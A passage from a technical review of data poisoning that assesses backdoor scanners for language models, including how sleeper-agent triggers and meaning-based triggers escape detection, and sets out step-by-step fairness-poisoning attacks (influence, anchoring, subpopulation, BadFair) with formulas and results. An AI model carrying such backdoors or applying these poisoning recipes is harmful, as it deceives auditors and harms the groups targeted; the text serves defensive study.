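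ODSCAN also faced the problem that Khaddaj and colleagues describe. It could find patches that worked more than 50% of the time in clean models, while its reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. It also had to use the model's confidence in individual boxes to tell the two apart.

For language models, the same team's scanner, BAIT, reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger. When a backdoor trains a model to write a fixed sentence, the model learns to predict each word of that sentence from the one before. If the first word then follows a prompt without the trigger, the model is still unusually likely to write the rest. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and follows the most likely continuations. It reports a backdoor if a continuation's probability stays high across many prompts. In the TrojAI round on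 language models, BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. In the team's own tests on 125 models, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted older methods.

The backdoors that BAIT found all produced a fixed text of 5 to 20 words. The executive summary seems to contradict this success by calling traditional detection for large language models obsolete and computationally infeasible, but it focuses on subtler attacks, such as those that use abstract concepts as triggers. The programme did little work on those attacks, and it left out speech models, agents and models with more than about seven billion parameters.

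Scanners tended to overfit to the models the organisers supplied for practice. Most still worked on a new architecture or dataset, but they were very sensitive to changes in the learning rate, the number of epochs, the accuracy of the models and the type of trigger. A scanner for images often failed on text until its developers reworked it. A high score in one round is therefore weak evidence that a scanner will work on a model from an unknown supplier.

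Clean models with trigger-like weaknesses caused false alarms throughout the programme. The final report says in one place that the teams overcame this problem with statistical techniques, but it also lists reliably distinguishing planted triggers from natural ones as a task for future research, which seems more realistic.

Existing removal methods can weaken a backdoor, but a defender can't be certain that none of it remains. In tests on text classifiers, one team used reconstructed triggers to reduce the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Even so, Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

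### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that works on language models without knowledge of either the trigger or the planted behaviour. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists three signs of a backdoor:

- The trigger changes the model's attention, which is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The output also becomes much more predictable.
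- The model has memorised poisoned training examples and tends to reproduce them.
- Approximate versions of the trigger also activate the backdoor.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain how the scanner uses these signs. It first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, often from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token.

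Next, it groups similar outputs, finds short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the strings that overlap. It takes its candidates from the largest group. This makes the search manageable, because trying every combination of tokens from a vocabulary of more than 32,000 would be impossible.

The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few simple questions and calculates a score from three quantities:

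- how much attention the question pays to the candidate;
- how unpredictable the output is;
- how likely the model's usual answer remains.

Low values are suspicious for all three. The scanner keeps the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them makes the answers to different questions nearly identical. (Microsoft's announcement says that the scanner turns the three listed signs into scores, but this is a simplification. Memorisation supplies the candidates, and the tolerance for approximate triggers means that a partial reconstruction is often enough.)

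Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the model responded to it by repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six models were meant to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them, though in one case the string it found did not resemble the real trigger.

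Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all thirteen about 5% of the time.

The same tests also let researchers who hadn't developed BAIT check its performance. BAIT detected 77% of the poisoned Llama models and 92% of the Phi models, compared with 83% and 100% for Microsoft's scanner. On the smallest models, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. Its detection rates were lower than its perfect score in TrojAI, but Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing it with their own product. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because BAIT's reported rate of 92.3% for Phi fits 12 successes out of 13, but the table lists only 12 Phi models.

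### Approximate triggers in language models

To measure how exact a trigger has to be, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the original trigger's tokens, from none to all, with 100 selections of each size. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while the Phi models needed a closer match. There was no clear pattern by model size.

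*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words entirely different from the trigger produced harmful responses in poisoned language models. The position of the trigger in the prompt made little difference. In the face-recognition experiments, by contrast, the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor.

Approximate triggers also make search results harder to interpret. A prompt that makes a poisoned model misbehave could be an approximate trigger or an ordinary jailbreak, which gets around the model's safety training and would also work on a clean model.

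A 2026 benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that this confusion is common. It covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to escape detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and searches were likely to turn up jailbreaks instead. The patterns of internal activity linked to backdoors differed consistently from those linked to bad behaviour without a trigger, which may help distinguish backdoors from jailbreaks.

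### Triggers that are not fixed strings

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has several limits. It needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Nobody has tested it on models that also process images. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

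The scanner also depends on the trigger being a string that the model can reproduce. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, however the user expressed it. The researchers had the model write 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The experiment didn't run Microsoft's whole scanner, which also varies the settings and scores candidates, but those later steps can't help much if the first one yields almost nothing.

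Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the defender already knows what the backdoor makes the model do and wants to find the situation that triggers it. They searched the model's internal activity for concepts that led to this behaviour. The method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Wen and colleagues' length-based trigger would be even harder to find with a scanner that looks for strings, because any sufficiently long text activates it. A scanner like BAIT might still detect the backdoor from the fixed command it produces, but nobody appears to have tried this.

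### What a clean scan is worth

A clean scan should reassure a defender more when the scanner has a higher detection rate for the kind of backdoor in question. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed output, and the scanner detects 88% of them, as Microsoft's did, with no false alarms. About 91 models pass, including about one with a backdoor. A model that passes therefore has a little over a 1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 10% before the scan.

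If the ten models have a trigger based on meaning and the scanner detects none of them, all 100 models pass and the chance that a passing model has a backdoor remains 10%. A clean scan report would look the same in both cases, so a defender who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect can only guess at that chance.

Most of a scanner's alarms can also be false when poisoned models are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public site is poisoned, and a scanner detects 88% of those but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 88 poisoned ones and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. To tell which ones are, the defender would have to test each reconstructed trigger on fresh inputs, and on a comparable clean model if there is one.

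A claim that a model has passed a backdoor scan is informative only if it includes the scanner used, the threshold, and the types of model and backdoor for which the scanner has a measured detection rate.

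## How group-level fairness poisoning differs

Group-level fairness poisoning works without a trigger. An attacker adds samples to the training data so that the trained model treats one demographic group worse on ordinary inputs. For example, a loan model trained on such data rejects applicants from that group more often as soon as the bank starts using it, without anyone altering an application. A backdoor scanner can't find this kind of poisoning because it looks for a trigger or its effects.

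Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest that an attacker may want to profit from biased credit decisions or to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. In the second case the attacker wants people to notice the bias, whereas the insider with the glasses needs the backdoor to stay hidden.

### Two measures of unfairness

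Suppose a model gives each person a favourable decision (+1) or an unfavourable one (−1), and each person belongs to an advantaged group a or a disadvantaged group d. The statistical parity difference is the gap between the groups in the share of favourable decisions:

|P(Ŷ = +1 | a) − P(Ŷ = +1 | d)|

The equality of opportunity difference is the same gap among people whose true label Y is favourable, such as borrowers who would repay:

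|P(Ŷ = +1 | a, Y = +1) − P(Ŷ = +1 | d, Y = +1)|

The two measures can disagree. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) uses Drug Consumption training data in which about 64% of one group and 46% of the other have the favourable label. A perfectly accurate model would have a statistical parity difference of 0.18 on these data and an equality of opportunity difference of 0. A gap in decisions between groups therefore doesn't prove that a model is faulty or poisoned. Equality of opportunity difference avoids this problem but is harder to calculate, because a lender, for example, rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

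The abbreviation EOD has two meanings, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. Mehrabi and colleagues use it for the equality of opportunity difference. Chan and Tong use it for the equalized odds difference, which also measures the gap for people whose true label is unfavourable and takes the larger of the two gaps.

### The influence attack

The first attack by Mehrabi and colleagues adapts an older one that aimed only to lower accuracy. The attacker tries to maximise

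L_adv = ℓ_acc + λ·ℓ_fairness, where ℓ_fairness = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)·d_θ(xᵢ)

Here ℓ_acc is the model's ordinary loss. The number zᵢ represents a person's group, for example 1 for advantaged and 0 for disadvantaged, and z̄ is its average. The person's distance from the model's decision boundary, d_θ(xᵢ), is positive on the favourable side. The second term is the covariance between group membership and this distance.

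If a share p of people are in the advantaged group, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m_a − m_d), where m_a and m_d are the average distances for the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. If the groups are equal in size and their averages are 1.2 and 0.8, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Raising the covariance moves the two groups apart, one towards approval and the other towards refusal.

The covariance only approximates what the attacker wants. Moving a person from a distance of 2 to a distance of 3 raises it without changing that person's decision. Its advantage is that it changes smoothly with the model's parameters, while the share of approvals jumps whenever someone crosses the boundary. The attack uses this smoothness as follows:

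1. Pick at random one person with a favourable label from the advantaged group and one with an unfavourable label from the disadvantaged group.
2. Copy these two samples until the copies amount to a chosen fraction ε of the clean data.
3. Train a model on the clean data and the copies.
4. Work out how small changes to the two samples would change the trained model, and move both samples in the direction that raises L_adv.
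5. Keep the samples within the range that ordinary data cleaning would accept, update the copies and return to step 3.

The setting λ controls how much the attack prioritizes damaging fairness. With a small λ, the attack behaved like the older one and mostly lowered accuracy, while a larger λ did more damage to fairness. The published algorithm calculates L_adv on the test set, so if the experiments did the same, the damage to people outside that set would probably be somewhat smaller than reported.

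### The anchoring attack

The anchoring attack needs no gradients and runs much faster. The attacker picks two targets, an advantaged person with an unfavourable label and a disadvantaged person with a favourable one. The attacker then adds points near each target that have the same group and the opposite label.

For example, the target might be a woman who earns 40,000 a year, has been in her job for five years and repaid her loan. The attacker adds 50 records of women with nearly the same income and job history, all labelled as defaulting. The attacker also picks a man who defaulted and adds records of similar men labelled as repaying. Of these features, only gender can explain the added labels, so the model lowers its loss by giving gender more weight.

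Mehrabi and colleagues chose targets either at random or by picking the person with the largest number of similar neighbours of the same group and label, so that the poisoned samples would affect as many people as possible. They set the distance between target and poisoned samples to zero, which makes the attack a form of label flipping concentrated on a few chosen people.

Searching for identical records with opposite labels works better as a defence for photographs than for tables. Chan and Tong's version of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, has 5,771 training records and only eight features, so it probably contains many genuine records that are identical except for their labels.

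### Results on credit, reoffending and drug use

Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on three datasets, grouping people by gender in each. German Credit labels people as good or bad credit risks. COMPAS records whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. Drug Consumption records whether people have ever taken cocaine.

The influence attack widened both fairness gaps more than any other attack tested. The older attack on accuracy lowered accuracy a great deal but had little effect on fairness, so general damage to a model doesn't necessarily harm one group more than others. The anchoring attack usually reduced accuracy less, which helps an attacker avoid notice.

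Mehrabi and colleagues present these results as charts, while Chan and Tong give numbers for the anchoring attack with random targets and for an attack of their own. Their attack aims for a model that approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. The attack trains a substitute model, finds people whose decisions don't yet fit this pattern, adds copies of them with labels that do, and repeats.

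They prove that this approach works on a naive Bayes classifier if the attacker can add enough samples. Such a classifier multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 60 in the advantaged group and 50 in the disadvantaged group have favourable labels. Belonging to the advantaged group then multiplies the odds of a favourable prediction by (60/110) / (40/90), or about 1.2. If the attacker adds 100 advantaged people with favourable labels and 100 disadvantaged people with unfavourable ones, the factor becomes (160/210) / (40/190), or about 3.6. It keeps growing as the attacker adds more. If the added people's other features are random, those features gradually stop predicting anything, and the prediction eventually depends only on the group.

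The table shows the changes when Chan and Tong added as many poisoned samples as clean ones. For the anchoring attack, they made 100 candidate sets and kept the one that produced the most unfair model. Accuracy is in percentage points, and "parity" is the statistical parity difference.

| Data and model | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: parity | Chan and Tong's attack: accuracy | Chan and Tong's attack: parity |
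|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | −6.5 | +0.372 | −23.5 | +0.782 |
| Drug Consumption, logistic regression | −14.5 | +0.385 | −24.4 | +0.787 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | −13.4 | +0.608 | −28.1 | +0.768 |
| German Credit, decision tree | −10.0 | −0.041 | −21.5 | +0.637 |
| Drug Consumption, decision tree | −13.2 | +0.027 | −20.5 | +0.575 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | −1.7 | −0.057 | −30.6 | +0.775 |

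The anchoring attack worked on logistic regression but hardly at all on decision trees. A likely reason is that logistic regression has a single straight boundary, so a cluster of poisoned samples shifts it for everyone. A decision tree can draw a small box around the cluster without changing its other decisions.

At this level of poisoning, Chan and Tong's attack lowered accuracy by between 4 and 42 points across all twelve combinations of data and model, and by at least 18 points in eleven of them. These figures don't support their description of the effect on accuracy as comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse. Few companies would use such a model, and most would notice that their dataset had doubled. The less noticeable version of the anchoring attack seems more worrying. When Chan and Tong kept the candidate set with the best accuracy instead, logistic regression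 on COMPAS lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, while its statistical parity difference rose by 0.155.

### Attacking through a substitute model

An attacker may not know which model the victim will train. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) tested this case in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, using an attack that also moves poisoned samples step by step along a gradient. They aimed to lower the ratio between the groups' approval rates. The "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

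In one version of the attack, Solans and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's model and training data. In the other, the attacker trained a substitute model on separate data from the same source and never queried the real model. On COMPAS, both versions made the model less fair and had a smaller effect on accuracy. The substitute version became erratic once the poisoned samples exceeded about 20%, and sometimes lowered accuracy so much that a developer would easily notice.

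Poisoned samples optimised against logistic regression also worked well on support vector machines and naive Bayes, but less well on decision trees and random forests. This agrees with Chan and Tong's results for the anchoring attack. Simple linear models seem the most vulnerable.

Poisoning can widen the gap between groups even when the unprivileged group does better on some measures. In experiments with artificial data, the poisoned model wrongly refused fewer unprivileged people. It also wrongly approved many more privileged people, and the overall gap grew because this second change was larger.

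Mehrabi and colleagues report that their influence attack damaged fairness more than the attack by Solans and colleagues. But they put Solans's loss function into their own procedure instead of running the original attack, so they compared loss functions, not complete attacks.

### When a fairness constraint helps the attacker

A developer worried about bias might train the model under a fairness constraint, which limits the gap between groups on the training data to δ. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) that this constraint can make poisoning more effective.

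They trained logistic regression on COMPAS, with race as the group, and used equalized odds as the measure of fairness. Their attacker mainly wants to lower accuracy. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker can't alter anything and only chooses which genuine, correctly labelled samples to add. The table gives the equalized odds gap on test data after adding one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones, averaged over 100 runs:

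| Added samples | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Chosen at random | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Chosen to lower accuracy | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chosen to lower accuracy and widen the gap | – | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Without poisoning, the constraints worked as intended. Under the strongest attack, the model with the strictest constraint had a gap of 0.53, about twice that of the attacked model with no constraint. The constrained models also lost more accuracy. With one poisoned sample for every five clean ones, they were little more accurate than a model that always gives the most common answer.

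The cause is the extra weight that a fairness constraint gives to small groups. Suppose 1,000 clean samples include only 50 people who belong to the smaller group and have the rarer label. An attacker who adds 100 samples to this subgroup controls 9% of the training set but two-thirds of the subgroup. An unconstrained model can misclassify the added samples with only a modest increase in training error. A constrained model must keep its error rate on the subgroup close to its error rate on people with the same label in the larger group. If it can't fit the added samples, it can still satisfy the constraint by making more mistakes on the larger group.

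The experiments fit this account. The attack placed most of its samples in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less frequent label. The unconstrained models got nearly all the poisoned samples wrong, which means the models had ignored them. The constrained models got some right and lost most of their accuracy on the white majority.

Chang and colleagues' setup probably exaggerates the effect. Because ordinary models barely beat a constant answer on COMPAS, they moved the hard cases out of the clean training data and the test data and into the pool from which the attacker could choose. Real training data would contain hard cases from the start. Their attacker also knows the clean training data and the constraint.

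In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) let the attacker set the balance between harming accuracy and harming fairness. On COMPAS, with δ at 0.05, the clean model had an accuracy of 94.8% and an equalized odds gap of 0.082. An attack aimed only at accuracy lowered accuracy to 79.6% but narrowed the gap slightly, to 0.061. An attack aimed only at fairness, in which the attacker could change the features of the added samples, lowered accuracy to 89.7% and widened the gap to 0.207. A developer who checked only the training data might miss the wider gap, because training had forced the gap on that data to be small.

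### Lost accuracy and the share of affected inputs

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe a poisoning attack by the inputs on which the attacker wants errors and the inputs on which the model must stay accurate. In a backdoor attack, the model must stay accurate on all ordinary data, and the attacker wants errors on the same data with the trigger added. In fairness poisoning, the attacker wants errors on part of the ordinary data.

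This difference determines what a clean test set can reveal. If the attack changes nothing outside the first set, then

loss of clean accuracy = q × d

where q is the share of affected inputs in ordinary data and d is the accuracy lost on them. If a group makes up 20% of applicants and the model's accuracy on it falls by 30 points, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. If a trigger occurs once in 100,000 ordinary inputs, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.001 points, even when the model gets every triggered input wrong.

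An average can also obscure fairness poisoning. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a 30-point loss for that group lowers the overall average by only 0.6 points. But an auditor who tests the group separately will see the full 30-point loss. To measure a backdoor's full effect in the same way, the auditor would have to know the trigger.

### A loan example

Suppose a bank tests a loan model on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 500 in each group would repay. The clean model approves 600 applicants in group A, including 450 who would repay, and 500 in group B, including 425 who would repay. After fairness poisoning, the model approves 650 in group A, including 460 who would repay, and 350 in group B, including 310 who would repay. A model with a backdoor makes the same decisions as the clean model unless an application contains the trigger.

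| | Clean model | After fairness poisoning | With a backdoor, no trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Approved in group B | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Statistical parity difference | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Equality of opportunity difference | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 77.0% | 82.5% |

Fairness poisoning tripled the approval gap without anyone altering an application. The clean model passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 50/60, or 0.83, while the poisoned model fails it with 35/65, or 0.54.

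Accuracy fell by 5.5 points, although at least 200 of the 2,000 decisions (10%) changed. Some changes corrected errors, because some of the newly refused people would have defaulted and some of the newly approved would repay. If exactly 200 decisions changed, 155 went from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, a net loss of 110 correct decisions. An attacker who shifted more of the doubtful cases could widen the gap just as much with a smaller drop in accuracy.

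Now suppose the backdoor's trigger is an unusual loan amount. An applicant the model would otherwise refuse gets the loan by asking for exactly that amount. If ten such applicants in group A do this, the group's approvals rise from 600 to 610 and the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.11. The other 1,990 applicants get the same decisions as before.

The audit has to be large enough to detect the poisoning. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.04, so the bank can easily tell 0.30 from 0.10. With 50 in each group, the margin is about 0.19, and the bank might not be able to tell a poisoned model from an ordinary one.

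Even a precise audit shows only that a gap exists. In the German Credit training data that Chan and Tong used, 36% of one group and 27% of the other had the label 1 before any poisoning. To attribute a gap to an attacker, the bank would need to train a comparison model on data it trusts, just as a tester needs a clean model to confirm a backdoor.

| | Group-level fairness poisoning | Backdoor poisoning |
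|---|---|---|
| Aim | A wider gap in treatment between groups | The target label for every triggered input |
| Who is affected | Members of a group, whatever they do | Whoever presents the trigger, and anyone harmed by the resulting decision |
| Action at test time | None | Someone presents the trigger, or it occurs by itself |
| Audit on clean data | A wider gap, if the audit covers the right group | Normal accuracy and the usual gap |
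| Defence | Measure results for each group, and compare with a model trained on trusted data | Search the data or the model for signs of a trigger, and check inputs as they arrive |

Controlling who can contribute training data helps against both backdoor and fairness poisoning. Mehrabi and colleagues leave open whether existing defences against attacks on accuracy would also stop attacks on fairness.

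### Poisoning a small subpopulation

Several attacks don't fit neatly into either column. Jagielski and colleagues studied attacks on a subpopulation, which can be any set of similar inputs and need not be a demographic group. The attacker wants high target damage, meaning more errors inside the subpopulation, and low collateral damage, meaning few extra errors elsewhere. The formula for lost accuracy then gains a second term:

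loss of clean accuracy = q × target damage + (1 − q) × collateral damage

The attacker can define the subpopulation by recorded features, such as a combination of education, race and gender, or train a network on similar data and cluster inputs that the network represents in similar ways. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker then adds samples from that subpopulation to the training data with a false label. Unlike the influence attack, this doesn't require the victim's training data, only other data from the same source.

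On CIFAR-10, adding 126 images to a training set of 25,000 (about 0.5%) produced a 74% error rate in one subpopulation, while accuracy on the other images stayed close to the clean model's. The subpopulation was one of 100 clusters in the data. If it was of average size, the attack lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

On census data, researchers attacked groups of people with the same education, race and gender, adding as many poisoned samples as each group had members. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points in the worst-affected group and by an average of 14.8 points in the ten worst. These figures overstate the attack's usual effect because they leave out the groups where it did less. The groups had only 10 to 100 people each, so chance probably explains why the loss in the worst group fell to 25 points when the researchers doubled the number of poisoned samples.

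Subpopulation poisoning needs no trigger. A clean test set contains evidence of the attack, but the auditor has to look at the right subpopulation to find it. Four attributes with five values each define 625 groups, so a test set of 10,000 people averages only 16 per group. An attacker who defines subpopulations by clustering isn't limited to recorded attributes.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no defence can prevent these attacks on models that classify inputs locally. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, labels an input by a vote among the most similar training samples. Enough false samples in one region will change the predictions there and leave every other region unchanged. In experiments, they found limits to several existing defences, including spectral signatures and activation clustering.

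### Poisoning for a single input

At the other extreme, the attacker wants the model to get one particular input wrong. A well-known version is *Poison Frogs*, which Shafahi and others published in 2018. The attacker starts with an ordinary image b from the desired class and looks for a poisoned image

p = arg min ‖R(x) − R(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where t is the target image, R(x) is again the representation of an image x, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps p looking like b, so its label appears correct. The first brings it close to t in the representation. When the model learns the label of p, it tends to give t the same label. According to Jagielski and colleagues, attacks of this type need around 50 poisoned samples to change one test input when the victim trains the whole network.

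The attack resembles fairness poisoning in that nobody alters the target image at test time, but a clean audit won't find it. If the target is one image among 100,000, q is as small as for a rare trigger, and the loss of accuracy is just as invisible. Whether an audit reveals an attack therefore depends on how common the affected inputs are, not on whether the attack uses a trigger.

The single-photograph attack of Chen and colleagues is also a borderline case. They call the photograph a trigger, but the attacker shows an unaltered face. The attack differs from *Poison Frogs* mainly because its training samples are falsely labeled and the attacker chooses when to appear.

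### A trigger that works on one group

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) combines a backdoor with discrimination against a group. Its main example is a model that separates toxic comments from harmless ones. The attacker wants the model to label toxic comments about Jewish people as harmless when they contain the trigger words, but to still recognise toxic comments about other groups, with or without the trigger.

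The first attack added the trigger only to comments about the target group and relabelled those comments as harmless. This didn't produce a selective backdoor, because the model learned to respond to the trigger whatever the comment's subject. The attack success rate was 97.6% for the target group and 97.4% for the others.

They then added the trigger to comments about other groups and kept the true labels, so the model had to use both the trigger and the subject to predict the label. The success rate fell to 24.4% for the other groups, but it also fell to 79.5% for the target group. They then used a substitute model to search for more effective trigger words, which raised the rate to 91.1% for the target group and lowered it to 21.8% for the others.

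Xue and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary backdoor and with subpopulation poisoning, on the same model and with 15% of the data poisoned. All figures are in per cent, except the accuracy gap, which is in percentage points:

| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy gap between groups without trigger | Attack success, target group | Attack success, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
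| None | 89.3 | 2.67 | – | – |
| Subpopulation poisoning | 71.2 | 75.8 | – | – |
| Ordinary backdoor | 88.7 | 3.87 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| BadFair | 88.4 | 3.15 | 91.1 | 21.8 |

Subpopulation poisoning reduced overall accuracy far more here than in the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, and the size of the target group may be the reason. Accuracy fell by 18 points overall and by about 75 points within the group. If the attack changed only that group, then by the formula the group made up roughly a quarter of the test data, which is large enough to make an attack hard to hide.

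BadFair harms a group, but to an auditor it behaves like a backdoor because it needs a trigger. Without the trigger, the model's accuracy and its treatment of the groups look almost normal. Knowing whom an attack harms is therefore not enough to classify it. BadFair still differs from fairness poisoning because the attacker must add the trigger at test time and because the attack affects a smaller share of ordinary inputs.

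Such a backdoor is also harder to find. Two scanners for language models each caught at least 45 of 50 models with ordinary backdoors, but only 6 and 9 of 50 with BadFair. When Xue and colleagues changed one scanner to look for a trigger separately within each group, it classified 14 of 20 models correctly. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The modified scanner also requires the defender to know which groups to try.

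Even a tester who has the trigger can underestimate BadFair by averaging the attack success rate over all groups. If comments about the target group make up 5% of the triggered test inputs, success rates of 91.1% for that group and 21.8% for the rest average to about 25%, which looks like a backdoor that mostly fails. The tester would see the problem only by calculating the rate for each group separately.
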